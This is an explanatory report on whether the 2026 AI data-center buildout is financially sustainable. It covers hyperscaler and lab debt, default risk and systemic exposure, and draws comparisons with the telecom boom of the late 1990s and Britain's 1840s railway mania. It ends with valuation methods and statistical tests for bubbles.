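The table combines Richter's figures and credit ratings from February with the coupons on long-term bonds that the companies sold in the autumn. The coupons come from *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). AAA is the highest rating, and anything below BBB− is "junk".

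| | Credit rating, February 2026 | Cash and short-term investments, end of 2025 ($ billion) | Cash from operations, 2025 ($ billion) | Coupon, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | AAA | 95 | 136 | 6.15% |
| Alphabet | AA+ | 127 | 165 | – |
| Amazon | AA− | 126 | 139 | – |
| Meta | AA− | 82 | 115 | 7.35% |
| Oracle | BBB | 16 | 20 | 8.65% |

Oracle's finances are much weaker than those of the other companies. At the end of 2025 it had $131 billion of debt, more than six times its yearly cash from operations, while Meta's $85 billion of debt was less than its yearly cash from operations. Oracle also pays an interest rate 2.5 percentage points higher than Microsoft's, which adds $625 million a year on a $25 billion loan. Two downgrades would make Oracle's debt junk, which some investors aren't allowed to hold.

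Oracle's results have improved since then. In the latest period that Moltzen compared, its operations generated $23.1 billion and its capex was $28.5 billion, a shortfall of $5.4 billion. That is smaller than Alphabet's shortfall, but Alphabet has eight times Oracle's savings.

Even the stronger companies are under some pressure. At the end of October the rating agency S&P changed its outlook for Meta to negative, which means it considers a downgrade more likely, and forecast a cash deficit of $71 billion for the company in 2027. Meta's savings would cover one such deficit, but a second would leave it about $60 billion short. That is roughly the total Meta has raised from the bond and share sales described above and the $15 billion of dollar bonds it sold in early November.

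Specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave have no large older business to support them, so lenders consider them much riskier. This shows in the prices of credit default swaps, which work like insurance and pay the buyer if a company fails to repay its debt. The table shows what it cost on November 30 to insure $10 million of debt for five years.

| | Payment up front | Payment per year | Implied chance of default within five years |
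|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | $2.3 million | $500,000 | About two in three |
| Oracle | $1 million | $100,000 | About one in four |
| Nvidia | $156,000 | $100,000 | About one in ten |

The last column assumes that lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default. The real chances of default are lower than the column shows, because sellers of insurance against default want a profit for taking the risk, and demand from nervous investors can push up the price. The companies' ranking and the direction of change are more informative than the exact figures. In July 2024 a buyer of this insurance on Oracle's debt received $260,000 up front, because the standard yearly payment was higher than the risk justified.

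Refinancing old debt is a minor problem for the large companies. Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon have to repay $9.5 billion of bonds in the first half of 2027, with an average coupon of about 2.9%. Replacing them at 7% would add roughly $400 million a year to their combined interest costs. New borrowing matters far more. Microsoft, Oracle, Meta and Alphabet raised $50 billion plus €15 billion in the eight days to November 5.

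AI labs are the hardest to place on this scale because they have relatively little ordinary debt but enormous contracts for computing power. Anthropic has $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit, which is more than any company in the first table held in cash at the end of 2025, while OpenAI still depends on its investors.

### What if the revenue arrives two years late?

Suppose four companies each rely on a data center like the small one described earlier, which costs $100 million and earns $35 million a year when full. The customers arrive two years late. An empty data center still costs $4 million a year for staff, maintenance and a minimum of electricity. The financing terms below are invented, but they are modeled on differences between real borrowers.

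| | How the company pays for the data center | Cash it must find over two years ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler | Borrows $20 million at 6% and repays it much later | 10 |
| Older technology company with large debts | Borrows $60 million at 8.65% and repays it much later | 18 |
| Specialist cloud company | Borrows $80 million at 11% and repays it over five years | 56 |
| AI lab | Borrows nothing but must pay $35 million a year in rent | 70 |

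The hyperscaler can pay its $10 million from advertising or retail income. The older technology company can probably pay too, although its credit rating may fall. The specialist cloud company has to find $56 million, mainly because its loan is due so soon, and it has no income from the data center. The lab owes the most and has no building to sell.

In practice, the lab often rents from the specialist cloud company. If the lab has $70 million in the bank, it keeps paying rent, and nobody else loses anything yet. If investors refuse to give the lab more money, it stops paying, and the cloud company defaults on its loans soon afterwards. Its lenders then take over the data center. If they are owed $80 million and can sell it for only $50 million in a weak market, they lose $30 million, and the cloud company's shareholders have already lost their $20 million.

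A lab that depends on new investment would probably fail first, followed by the specialist cloud companies and developers that rent to it. OpenAI and the companies that rely on its rent are the most exposed. Oracle would be next, because it has large debts and OpenAI is an important customer. Anthropic could keep paying for much longer than OpenAI.

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft would be very unlikely to default, but their shareholders would still lose a great deal. If the roughly $438 billion of servers the four are buying in 2026 stood idle for two years, the servers would lose a third of their six-year life, which is equivalent to about $146 billion of the purchase price. A hyperscaler that had guaranteed a failed developer's debts would also have to pay those.

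A delay this complete is unlikely, since customers were still taking almost all new capacity at the end of 2026. A milder delay would cause failures in the same order. In the example, the specialist cloud company needs about $33 million a year to cover its normal running costs and first loan payment, so it would run short if revenue were only 10% below the expected $35 million. The same shortfall would barely affect the hyperscaler.

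### Who holds the debt?

Lenders outside the technology industry would share the losses. The Fed found that high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending funds hold the riskier parts of the debt that developers raise against hyperscalers' leases. Moltzen also lists pension funds and banks, so some of the losses could fall on people with a life insurance policy or a pension who have never bought a technology share.

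The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to big technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities. That figure includes many borrowers that would survive an AI bust, so it is far above what the banks could lose. A loss of 5% of that exposure would be about $50 billion. Banks' capital, the money that absorbs such losses, was close to a record high, and the Fed considered the banking system sound.

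Other lenders have less protection. The Fed reported that leverage at large life insurers was high by historical standards and that some private lending funds were already limiting withdrawals. Investors who can't withdraw money from one fund may sell other assets instead, so problems in AI lending could spread to unrelated markets.

Barr warned that hidden exposures can make a sell-off worse, because investors who don't know who will take the losses may pull out of every company that could be affected. The Fed thought that the largest technology companies could absorb some of the damage in a downturn, but that this would expose them to larger losses than their balance sheets suggest. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, said in November that its staff had begun to model scenarios ranging from an AI-driven growth boom to a disappointment.

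The Bank of England reached similar conclusions two weeks later. It estimated that hyperscalers' debts and off-balance-sheet commitments together exceeded $4 trillion (Morningstar, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026). It expected AI companies to need still more money in 2027 and to raise it in more parts of the financial system. In its view, the commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue.

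The Bank could point to one week in November when companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, and some hedge funds made the fall worse by cutting their borrowing. Other markets were barely affected, and share prices partly recovered. That is mildly reassuring about a short fall in share prices, but it was only a partial test because no large borrower failed that week. The Bank thought a more severe fall could force international investors to sell government bonds as well.

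The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warned that AI companies were borrowing more while circular financing made it hard to judge real customer demand. These central banks described how losses would spread if AI revenue disappointed, not whether it would, and none predicted a crisis.

### How much does the US economy depend on it?

Workers and suppliers would also suffer if construction stopped. In February 2026, Jensen estimated that technology investment had added half a percentage point to US growth in 2025 and would add a full point in 2026. He also expected it to raise prices for technology equipment and, in some regions, for electricity.

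The estimate for 2026 is about right if it covers more than the four largest companies. When Jensen wrote, those four planned to spend about $240 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, or roughly 0.7% of US GDP. By October, the planned increase had grown to about $320 billion, or nearly 1% of GDP.

These figures overstate the effect on American output, because statisticians subtract imported equipment when they calculate GDP. Suppose a company builds a $100 million data center in Ohio, and $45 million goes to foreign makers of chips and servers. Investment rises by $100 million, but US output rises by only $55 million. If the same share applied to the whole $320 billion increase, the boost to growth would fall from nearly one percentage point to about half a point. The 45% is only an illustration. Hyperscalers also build some data centers abroad, and those add even less to US output.

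Imports would also reduce the damage to the US economy if spending fell. If the four companies cut their capex by $320 billion, back to the 2025 level, the direct loss to US output would be about 0.5% of GDP under the same assumption. Chip and server makers in Asia would bear much of the rest.

The indirect effects in the United States could be larger. Jensen thought a big enough fall in share prices would make households feel poorer and spend less, and make it harder for companies to raise money, as happened in 2000. Both effects would coincide with the fall in construction. The economy is also likely to depend more on data centers in the next few years than it did in 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh expects investment in them to average about 3.6% of US GDP from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the country devoted to its major canal, railroad or highway booms.

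## How close is the comparison with 1999?

People who compare AI spending with 1999 may mean the dot-com boom, when investors bid up the shares of young internet companies, or the telecom boom of the same period, when companies laid far more optical fiber than their customers needed. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose about 600% between 1995 and March 2000, then fell 78% by October 2002.

Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician who worked at AT&T's research laboratories during the boom, estimated in *Technology manias* (2008) that real capital investment was only $10 billion to $20 billion in the dot-com bubble, compared with $150 billion in the telecom bubble. He considered the dot-coms a great success for society, because Yahoo alone had more than paid for all the failures. The dot-com crash was mainly a fall in share prices, while the telecom crash also followed a huge misallocation of capital.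 Telecom is therefore the better comparison for the hyperscalers' capex, and the dot-coms for the share prices of AI start-ups.

### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

Congress opened the US telecom market to more competition in 1996. *The Telecommunications Crash* (Litan, 2002) reports that companies spent more than $500 billion on fiber, switches and wireless networks over the next five years. Odlyzko's figure of $150 billion is smaller, presumably because he counted only the spending he attributed to the bubble.

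Many of the builders believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* traced the claim to UUNet, the internet subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom. A 1997 paper by the software company Inktomi cited UUNet's chief scientist, Michael O'Dell, as the source. The US Commerce Department repeated the claim in April 1998, and analysts, journalists and executives spread it further.

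Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.5-fold a year. Traffic did grow roughly that fast in 1995 and 1996, when web browsers brought ordinary consumers online. Odlyzko's *Internet growth* showed that traffic only about doubled each year from 1997 on. Over four years, doubling annually multiplies traffic by 16, while doubling every 100 days multiplies it by about 25,000.

Simple arithmetic would have exposed the error. Odlyzko calculated that if traffic had doubled every three months from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, each of the world's 500 million internet users would have averaged 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most had modems that could carry at most 28,000 bits per second.

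Dreazen reported that UUNet routinely counted network capacity as traffic. In *off-topic*, a post to a mailing list for network engineers, Odlyzko (2010) agreed that UUNet's executives had mostly been describing capacity, and only that of UUNet's own network.

Experienced engineers at large networks knew by the late 1990s that the claim was false. When Odlyzko asked why they had kept quiet, some said they had not wanted to criticize a colleague in front of outsiders, and others said the claim was useful when they wanted a bigger budget. AT&T's internet division had been telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. When Odlyzko persuaded its staff in 2000 that the true figure was about twofold, many seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, which meant the company was gaining market share.

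### From shortage to glut

The boom began with a shortage of capacity. O'Dell said in 1997 that "the capacity crunch is real", and Odlyzko's correspondents confirmed that a lack of equipment had held back traffic that year. Capacity then grew much faster than traffic.

When capacity grows faster than traffic, the share of a network in use can fall quickly. On a link between Switzerland's academic network and the United States, traffic grew by 88% a year between May 1996 and February 2001, while capacity grew by 165% a year. Traffic ended up about 20 times higher, but the share of capacity in use fell to about a fifth of its starting level. Some of the spare capacity was useful, because users wanted quick responses and a nearly full link is slow.

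In June 2001, only 5% of the fiber in the ground was active, Deseret News reported. A year later, the research firm Telegeography put the figure for the United States at 2.7%, and Litan wrote that no more than 2% of North America's new long-distance capacity was in use.

These percentages make the waste look larger than it was. Digging a trench costs far more than adding extra strands of fiber to it, so a sensible company lays spare strands. Telecom companies argued that measures of supply should leave out "dark" fiber, which has no equipment attached to send light through it. But more than a dozen companies had built expensive networks, many of which duplicated one another. Odlyzko estimated that about $100 billion of the spending on long-distance fiber was wasted.

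The long-distance networks also could not reach many customers at high speed. According to Litan, only about 8% of US households had broadband, although more than 90% could buy it. Most people did not yet see a reason to pay for it.

Once a network exists, carrying more data on it costs almost nothing, so a company with empty fiber will accept almost any price. Bandwidth prices fell by an average of 65% in each of two years, to about an eighth of their starting level. A ten-year contract for a line that could carry nearly 600 conversations cost $12 million in 1999 and $1.8 million in 2001.

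The builders could not repay their debts at those prices. Telecom companies owed $650 billion, according to *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* (InternetNews). *The Great Telecom Implosion* (Starr, 2002) reports that by September 2002, 23 of them had gone bankrupt and half a million people had lost their jobs. Shareholders lost about $2 trillion, and the failed companies' bondholders recovered little more than a fifth of their money. WorldCom turned out to have more than $7.4 billion of accounting irregularities.

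### Who profited from the fiber?

Suppose a network cost $100 million and its owners need a 10% return, or $10 million a year after running costs. If the owner goes bankrupt and someone buys the network for $20 million, the buyer needs only $2 million a year for the same return. The buyer can therefore cut prices and still earn that return, which puts pressure on rivals that have not yet gone bankrupt. Dreazen expected companies that emerged from bankruptcy without their old debts to undercut rivals in this way.

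Some buyers did profit. Metromedia Fiber Network went bankrupt in 2002 and emerged the next year as AboveNet. In 2011 AboveNet earned $72 million on revenue of $472 million, and in 2012 Zayo, a larger fiber company, bought it for $2.2 billion. Level 3, another fiber company, raised $500 million in 2002 from a group led by Warren Buffett and began buying weaker rivals. But its shares had already lost more than 95% of their value, so the company's survival did not protect its early shareholders.

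The largest gains went to people who used the networks. Search engines, online shops and cloud computing all benefited from cheap bandwidth. A similar outcome for AI would help software companies and their customers but hurt whoever paid full price for the data centers.

### Then and now

Slok (2026), in *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast*, compared the two booms as shares of US GDP. Telecom investment peaked at 1.2% in 2000. Hyperscaler capex rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 1.4% in 2025, and analysts expected it to be about 3% a year from 2027 to 2029. Other measures differ slightly. Advisor Perspectives (2025) cited technology analyst Paul Kedrosky's estimate of 1.2% for AI in 2025, against peaks of 1% for telecom and 6% for railroads.

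The table combines these figures with the companies' results up to the third quarter of 2026.

| | Telecom boom | AI build-out |
|---|---|---|
| Investment as a share of US GDP | 1.2% at the peak in 2000 | 1.4% in 2025, a little over 2% in 2026 |
| Capacity in use | 2% to 5% of fiber in 2001–02 | Nearly all chips in service, though some await power |
| Growth in demand | Traffic roughly doubled each year | In a year, revenue grew 39% at AWS and 103% at Google Cloud |
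| Price of capacity | Fell 65% a year in 2000–02 | Rents for older chips stopped falling in 2026 |
| Source of funds | Mostly debt | Mostly the companies' own cash, with fast-growing outside funding |
| Builders' profits | Many could not pay their debts | Operating margins of 38.6% at AWS and 36% at Google Cloud |
| Life of the assets | About 20 years or more for fiber | Five or six years for servers, much longer for buildings |

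Most of the rows favor AI, but the comparison is too generous because the figures for unused fiber come from 2001 and 2002, after the crash had begun. In 1997 a telecom executive could have truthfully said that demand exceeded supply, as Amazon and Microsoft say now, yet there was a glut within four years.

A better reason for optimism is that demand is easier to verify now than it was in 1999. The telecom builders relied on a growth rate that came from one company and that few outsiders could check. AI companies also quote impressive growth in tokens and contracts, but investors can compare those numbers with audited revenue and with the prices customers pay to rent chips.

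Investors also compare the leading equipment suppliers, Cisco in 1999 and Nvidia now. In March 2000 Cisco was briefly the world's most valuable company, at well over 100 times its yearly profit. Nvidia had $81.6 billion of revenue in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, as Wang and Chen noted. If half of that were profit, Nvidia would earn about $163 billion a year at that rate. To be as expensive relative to profit as Cisco was, it would have to be worth more than $16 trillion, about half of US GDP. Its market value first passed $5 trillion in October 2025. Nvidia's profits could still fall, though, because they depend on the capex whose return is in dispute.

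### What would an overbuild leave behind?

Supporters of the spending sometimes argue that even surplus data centers would eventually be useful. The fiber laid during the dot-com boom did eventually run at capacity, although Dubach notes that this took a decade and several dozen bankruptcies. Fiber can stay usable that long. The transatlantic cable TAT-14, for example, was in service from March 2001 to December 2020.

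Waiting was still expensive for investors. At a 9% cost of capital, a $100 million asset that earns nothing for ten years must then be worth about $237 million for its owners to break even.

AI chips would not stay useful through a ten-year wait for customers. If customers arrived six years late at the small data center described earlier, its $60 million of servers would have reached the end of their expected life, while the $40 million building and power equipment would still have an accounting value of $28 million. A $100 million fiber network with a 25-year life would still have an accounting value of $76 million. If about three-quarters of the data center's $100 million had gone to short-lived equipment, as in Microsoft's recent spending, only $17.5 million would remain.

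Fiber also ages differently from chips. Odlyzko pointed out that if demand doubled every year, a customer who leased a fixed amount of capacity for 25 years would need almost ten times as much after three years, so the lease would be useful for only about that long. But the owner of the fiber could attach faster equipment to the same glass. A chip's owner can raise its output with better software but can't upgrade the chip itself. Unused fiber costs little to keep, while a chip uses expensive electricity whenever it runs.

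Grid connections would probably be the most valuable asset left. They take years to obtain, and another data center or a factory could use the power. Buildings would be worth less because they might need refitting for newer chips. Cheap secondhand chips would help universities and small companies, but only for a few years.

The telecom companies had plenty of long-distance fiber but too few fast connections to homes, which limited demand for the fiber. AI's most visible shortage, electricity, limits supply instead. The nearest equivalent to the missing home connections is customers' limited ability to use what AI produces. The programmers described earlier, for example, wrote far more code with AI than they turned into new releases. If customers don't get better at using AI's output, data centers could have spare capacity even as AI improves.

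### Railways in the 1840s

Britain's Railway Mania of 1845 to 1848 was much larger, relative to GDP, than either boom in the table. Odlyzko put railway investment at £200 million, equal to 40% of one year's British GDP. If hyperscaler capex follows the forecasts Slok cited, its total over the five years to 2029 will equal about 13% of one year's US GDP, about a third of the railway share.

Railways had good revenue growth before the mania, and investors expected it to become spectacular.

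| Year to June | Railway revenue (£ million) | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.54 | – |
| 1844 | 5.07 | 12% |
| 1845 | 6.21 | 22% |
| 1850, as investors implicitly expected | 30–50 | 37% to 52% a year |

At the top of that range, railway revenue would have equaled a tenth of British GDP, as much as the entire national budget. Forecasts for individual lines could be just as careless. Edward Watkin, a railway manager, recalled in 1868 that a man paid to estimate traffic had counted the sheep in a town on the day of its fair. The man assumed there would be as many every day of the year, then doubled or trebled the number to allow for "development", which implied that the line would pay 15% from sheep alone.

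Insiders at the railway companies could see by 1848 that demand was too low, but creative accounting delayed the collapse until 1849. Odlyzko estimates that investors lost about a third of their money. Society lost much less, because even lines that had not repaid their shareholders let passengers travel faster and factories send goods further.

The Times, The Economist and a member of Parliament, James Morrison, all opposed the railway mania of the 1840s. They may have been easier to ignore because of a smaller railway boom in the 1830s. That boom had seemed to end badly, but by the early 1840s people regarded its railways as a success and thought the bubble had burst too soon. An investor who learned from the 1830s that sceptics give up too early would have lost money in the 1840s. Railway investments succeeded and failed within about a decade of each other, so knowing that railways would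 change the world was not enough to tell whether a particular year's investment would be profitable.

### Carlota Perez's two periods

The economist Carlota Perez argued in 2002 that each technological revolution follows a similar pattern. In the first period, which she calls installation, investors get excited about a new technology and pay for far more of it than the economy can yet use. A financial crash usually follows. In the next period, deployment, businesses and governments learn to use the technology well, and the gains spread through the economy.

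Her account explains how a bubble can help pay for something valuable. Fiber fits it well, and electricity fits in one respect, because its productivity gains came late. Wang and Chen cite the economic historian Paul David, who argued that companies had to reorganize their work before a new technology such as the electric dynamo raised their productivity.

The theory is much less helpful to an investor deciding what to do in 2026. It doesn't predict when a crash would happen, how far prices would fall or which companies would survive. It also rests on only about five technological revolutions since the 1770s, and historians can disagree about when each began.

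AI is hard to place in her scheme. If it belongs to the computer revolution, the crash of 2000 was the turning point and AI is part of the productive period that followed. If AI is a new revolution, it may still be in its installation period, with a crash to come. AI could be useful and growing fast in either case, so current results can't show which reading is right. The theory gives one reason to doubt that a crash would end AI's development, since deployment usually follows a crash.

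### Do the fastest-growing companies disappoint shareholders?

There have been only a few great building booms, but thousands of individual companies have expanded quickly. In 2004 the finance researchers Titman, Wei and Xie tested whether companies that sharply raise capex later earn lower share returns. They compared each company's capex as a share of sales with its average over the previous three years, so a company that usually spends 10% of its sales on capex and then spends 20% has an increase of 100%. Shares in the companies with the largest increases later returned less than their risk would predict.

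In *What is Behind the Asset Growth and Investment Growth Anomalies?*, Fu (2011) repeated the comparison with US data from July 1968 to December 2009. Shares in the tenth of companies with the lowest investment growth returned 0.57 percentage points a month more over the following year than shares in the tenth with the highest, or about 7 percentage points a year.

Cooper, Gulen and Schill (2008), in *Asset Growth and the Cross‐Section of Stock Returns*, used a broader measure, the yearly percentage change in a company's total assets. Each year they sorted US companies outside finance into ten groups by this measure and followed their shares for the next 12 months. The results below cover 1968 to 2003 and come from LeCompte's summary, also titled *Asset Growth and the Cross-Section of Stock Returns*.

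| | Slowest-growing tenth | Fastest-growing tenth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return above or below what risk predicts, each company counting equally | 9.1% | −10.4% | 19.5 points |
| Same measure, large companies counting for more | – | – | 8.4 points |
| Actual return, large companies counting for more | 18% | 5% | 13 points |

The slow growers outperformed in 91% of the years if each company is weighted equally, and in 71% if large companies are given more weight. The effect lasted up to five years.

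Researchers disagree about the reason. Titman and his colleagues thought investors underestimate how much managers like building empires, because the effect was stronger when managers had more freedom over investment and when hostile takeovers were rare. This explanation fits Meta well, where Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes. Cooper and his colleagues thought investors expect past growth to last longer than it does. Other economists argue that a company becomes less risky once it has turned its plans into working assets, so investors accept a lower return. If so, low share returns wouldn't mean the company had wasted its money.

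Fu found that the poor results came from fast-growing companies that had also raised a lot of outside money in the previous year. Of the companies in the fastest-growing tenth, 87% had made at least one large sale of shares or debt. Companies that grew quickly without raising so much money performed no worse than slower-growing ones. Fu also found that the high returns of shrinking companies came largely from a gap in the database, which left out the final returns of more than 90% of companies whose shares stopped trading. Those final returns averaged about −30%.

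This makes the hyperscalers' change of financing in 2026 more worrying. While they paid for their expansion themselves, they resembled the fast growers that did no worse than other companies. Since then, they have raised far more from lenders and shareholders. But the large issuers Fu studied raised large amounts relative to their size, whereas Alphabet's $84.75 billion share sale is small for a company worth trillions.

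The hyperscalers are also growing far more slowly than the typical company in the fastest-growing group, whose assets grew by about 130% in a year. A company with $600 billion of assets would have to add $780 billion to match that, which is more than Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend on capex in 2026. The hyperscalers look more extreme on the measure that Titman and his colleagues used, which is based on capex as a share of sales. The four companies' capex is rising by nearly 80% in 2026, so if their sales rise by 20%, that share will grow by almost half. By comparison, more than half of the companies in Fu's data had negative investment growth.

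Even a strong average across many companies is weak evidence about four that are making the same bet. Among hundreds of fast-growing companies, an investor could expect some to fail and others to succeed, but the hyperscalers will probably do well or badly together. The research is a reason to expect somewhat lower share returns than the companies' growth might suggest, especially if they keep raising outside money, though it doesn't measure what their data centers will earn.

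### What had changed by late 2026

By autumn 2026, the way the big technology companies paid for construction had become much more like 1999, and three of the four largest hyperscalers had negative free cash flow. In July, Econbrowser's *Imagine* (2026) had argued that the comparison with 2000 did not fit on this point, because most of the companies could fund their investment from retained earnings and were only starting to borrow.

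Suppliers also took on more of their customers' risk in both periods. Telecom equipment makers lent money to their customers, and Nvidia has guaranteed OpenAI's rent at the Ohio campus. Telecom companies sold one another network capacity in what critics called hollow swaps, which made demand look stronger than it was. The circular deals between cloud companies and AI labs raise a similar concern, although the labs do use the computing power.

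The largest builders have profitable older businesses, which makes them far stronger than WorldCom or Global Crossing were. OpenAI and the specialist cloud companies are much more like the telecom builders. No fraud like WorldCom's has come to light at the hyperscalers. The dispute over depreciation concerns estimates that the companies publish and critics can check.

In 2000, telecom and other business investment kept rising for about three quarters after share prices peaked. In a thought experiment, Econbrowser applied the same delay to AI and found that if AI shares had peaked in the second quarter of 2026, investment would peak in early 2027. Professional forecasters expected investment to keep growing. But because investment can keep rising after share prices peak, strong capex guidance for 2027 doesn't rule out a repeat of 2000.

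## What do share prices, statistical tests and investor surveys show?

Shareholders disliked the 2026 spending plans from the start. Early in the year, Microsoft's shares dropped more than 10% after its results, and in February Amazon's fell for nine trading days in a row. AMD's shares also dropped more than 10% after its results, although it sells AI chips to the companies building data centers and spends little on data centers itself.

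When Alphabet's shares fell more than 7% in July, the decline spread to other companies. An index of the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Nvidia, Tesla and the four largest hyperscalers) lost 4.8% that day, Wittenstein and Vlastelica reported. Jason Lemire of the investment firm Bold Wealth Partners told them that investors had once wanted as much capex as possible, but "now it is the less the better". Shares in Apple, which had avoided spending heavily on AI, gained 15% that month.

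A larger fall followed the October results. Alphabet's shares were down about 9% in after-hours trading and almost 13% by the end of the next day. According to Chittum, it was the worst day in the company's history and erased $500 billion of market value. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after its results, while Microsoft's rose about 4%.

Politics and personnel then moved the market as much as any company's results did. The November figures come from *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026), *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026) and *'Gut check': How will the stock market end 2026?* (ABC News, 2026). The December figures come from *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (Xinhua, 2026).

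| 2026 | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Main news |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 5 | −4.4% | −5.5% | Critics of data centers did well in the midterm elections |
| November 20 | −3.7% | −5.3% | Doubts about AI spending, and fears of tighter rules after the elections |
| Late November, one day | – | +6.5% | Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive |
| December 4 | −1.5% | −2.4% | OpenAI's revenue was below its target |

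On November 20 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, was more than 10% below its record of October 6. It then recovered part of the loss. Even after the fall on December 4, it was 6% to 7% higher than at the start of the year, and the Nasdaq was 3% to 4% higher.

### Reading a fall after a spending increase

If a company announces $20 billion of extra capex, its market value should rise by $4 billion if investors think the new data centers will be worth $24 billion, and fall by $6 billion if they think the data centers will be worth only $14 billion. A fall after a capex increase is therefore evidence that investors expect a return below the cost of capital. The fall in Alphabet's shares in July is better evidence than most, because its cloud revenue beat forecasts on the same day, which should have pushed the shares up.

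The evidence is still weak because that fall was much larger than the increase in planned spending. Alphabet was worth about $3.9 trillion before its October fall. At a similar value in July, a 7% drop would be about $270 billion, but Alphabet had raised its 2026 capex guidance by only $20 billion since February. Even if it wasted all of that increase, shareholders would lose only $20 billion. For capex alone to explain the rest, investors would have to expect Alphabet to spend about $900 billion on data centers worth 30% less than they cost, which is more than four years of spending at its 2026 rate. They may have expected that, but they may also have been worried about search, interest rates or the price they had paid for the shares.

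Researchers usually try to isolate the effect of a company's own news by subtracting the market's movement from the change in its share price. That doesn't work well here, because the other companies' shares probably fell in response to Alphabet's announcement. If the seven companies count equally in the index, the other six fell by an average of about 4.4% on the day of Alphabet's drop. Subtracting that leaves less than three percentage points of Alphabet's drop.

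The share price moves after the October results are even harder to attribute to capex. Alphabet and Amazon left their spending guidance unchanged. Alphabet's search revenue grew 12% instead of the expected 15%, a shortfall of about $1.7 billion in the quarter, and Amazon's sales and profit were below forecasts. Microsoft beat forecasts, but it also spent less than analysts expected because of late deliveries. The rise in its share price is consistent with investors rewarding growth, lower capex or both.

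In November, Reuters' *Wall Street ends higher as battered AI stocks gain in volatile week* (2026) attributed the market's losses to fears of stricter AI regulation and of interest rates staying high. Regulation could reduce the return on data centers, so that part of the fall is relevant to the spending. The part caused by interest rates is weak evidence about expected profits, as is a 6.5% rise in the Nasdaq in response to one executive's return.

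The fall on December 4 is easier to connect to returns. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Oracle, which depends heavily on OpenAI's contracts, fell to its lowest price in more than three years. CoreWeave was down 12% an hour before the close, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026), and SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss in Tokyo. More companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Rising interest rates can't have caused the drop either, because the yield on ten-year US government bonds fell that day. Investors seem to have lowered their estimates of what OpenAI can pay its suppliers. Nvidia's 7.8% loss had other causes as well, including a report that it would miss a deadline for filing its accounts.

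### Comparing prices with future cash

Share prices can't show whether share prices are too high, so economists compare them with an estimate of value. The standard method is discounted cash flow, which adds up the free cash flow (FCF) expected in each year and a terminal value for everything after year n:

Value = FCF₁ ÷ (1 + r) + FCF₂ ÷ (1 + r)² + … + (FCFₙ + terminal value) ÷ (1 + r)ⁿ

Here r is the cost of capital. Wang and Chen define "residual exuberance" as the logarithm of the price minus the logarithm of this estimated value. It is zero when the two are equal and about 0.4 when the price is 50% above the estimate. If it keeps rising, a bubble becomes more likely.

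The estimate is least reliable for the companies that people argue about most. If a company's free cash flow is expected to be negative for the next five years, more than 100% of its estimated value comes from later years, for which the forecasts are guesses.

For profitable companies, a shortcut avoids some of the guessing. A company that pays out all its profit, and whose profit stays the same forever, is worth its yearly profit divided by the cost of capital. At 9%, that is 11.1 times profit. New investment that earns exactly 9% adds nothing to this value, because the return only covers the cost of the capital. If investors pay more than 11.1 times profit, they must therefore expect new investment to earn more than 9%.

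In July 2026, Microsoft's shares cost about 19 times its expected profit, compared with a ten-year average of 27, and Meta's cost about 14 times, compared with 20.

| | Price as a multiple of expected profit | Part of the price that relies on high-return investment, at 9% | The same, at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 19 | 42% | 25% |
| Meta | 14 | 21% | None |

These were not bubble prices by the usual standards. But the calculation depends on today's profits lasting, and they could fall as depreciation rises or AI takes business from older products. Brad Warden, a portfolio manager at Nomura Asset Management, told Wittenstein and Vlastelica that the shares looked cheap but were "guilty until proven innocent".

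The last two columns also show that the result of every test of this kind depends on the assumed cost of capital. At 9%, Meta's shareholders are paying for some very profitable new investment, and at 7% they are paying for none. Someone who thinks the share price is wrong may instead have the wrong cost of capital. The economist Eugene Fama has long argued that any test of whether a market misprices shares also tests the model used to value them. If the share price differs from the model's valuation, the test can't show which is wrong.

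### Tests for explosive prices

Other methods use the path of prices instead of an estimate of value. They are based on the idea that a bubble can last only while it grows. Suppose $10 of a $100 share price is a bubble. If investors require a 9% annual return, that $10 has to grow by 9% a year. If they also see a one-in-five chance each year that it will vanish, it has to grow by about 36% in each year it survives to make up for the risk. Profits rarely grow that fast for long, so the gap between the price and profits widens at an increasing rate.

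The SADF and GSADF tests, which the econometrician Peter Phillips and his colleagues developed, look for this acceleration. They use a regression of the form:

Δyₜ = α + βyₜ₋₁ + ψ₁Δyₜ₋₁ + … + ψₖΔyₜ₋ₖ + εₜ

The variable y is a price or, better, a ratio such as price to sales. Δyₜ is its latest change, the ψ terms account for recent changes, and ε is random error. The important number is β. If β is zero, the level of the ratio has no effect on its next change. If β is negative, a high ratio tends to fall back. If β is positive, a high ratio tends to rise further. If β is 0.05 and the other terms are zero, a ratio of 10 would rise by 0.5 in the next period and a ratio of 20 would rise by 1.

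A bubble may cover only part of the data, so SADF runs the regression many times. Every run starts at the beginning of the data but ends later than the one before, and the test keeps the strongest result. GSADF also varies the starting date, which helps it find a second bubble after an earlier one has burst. Testing so many periods will produce some apparent explosions by chance, so both tests require stronger evidence than a single regression would.

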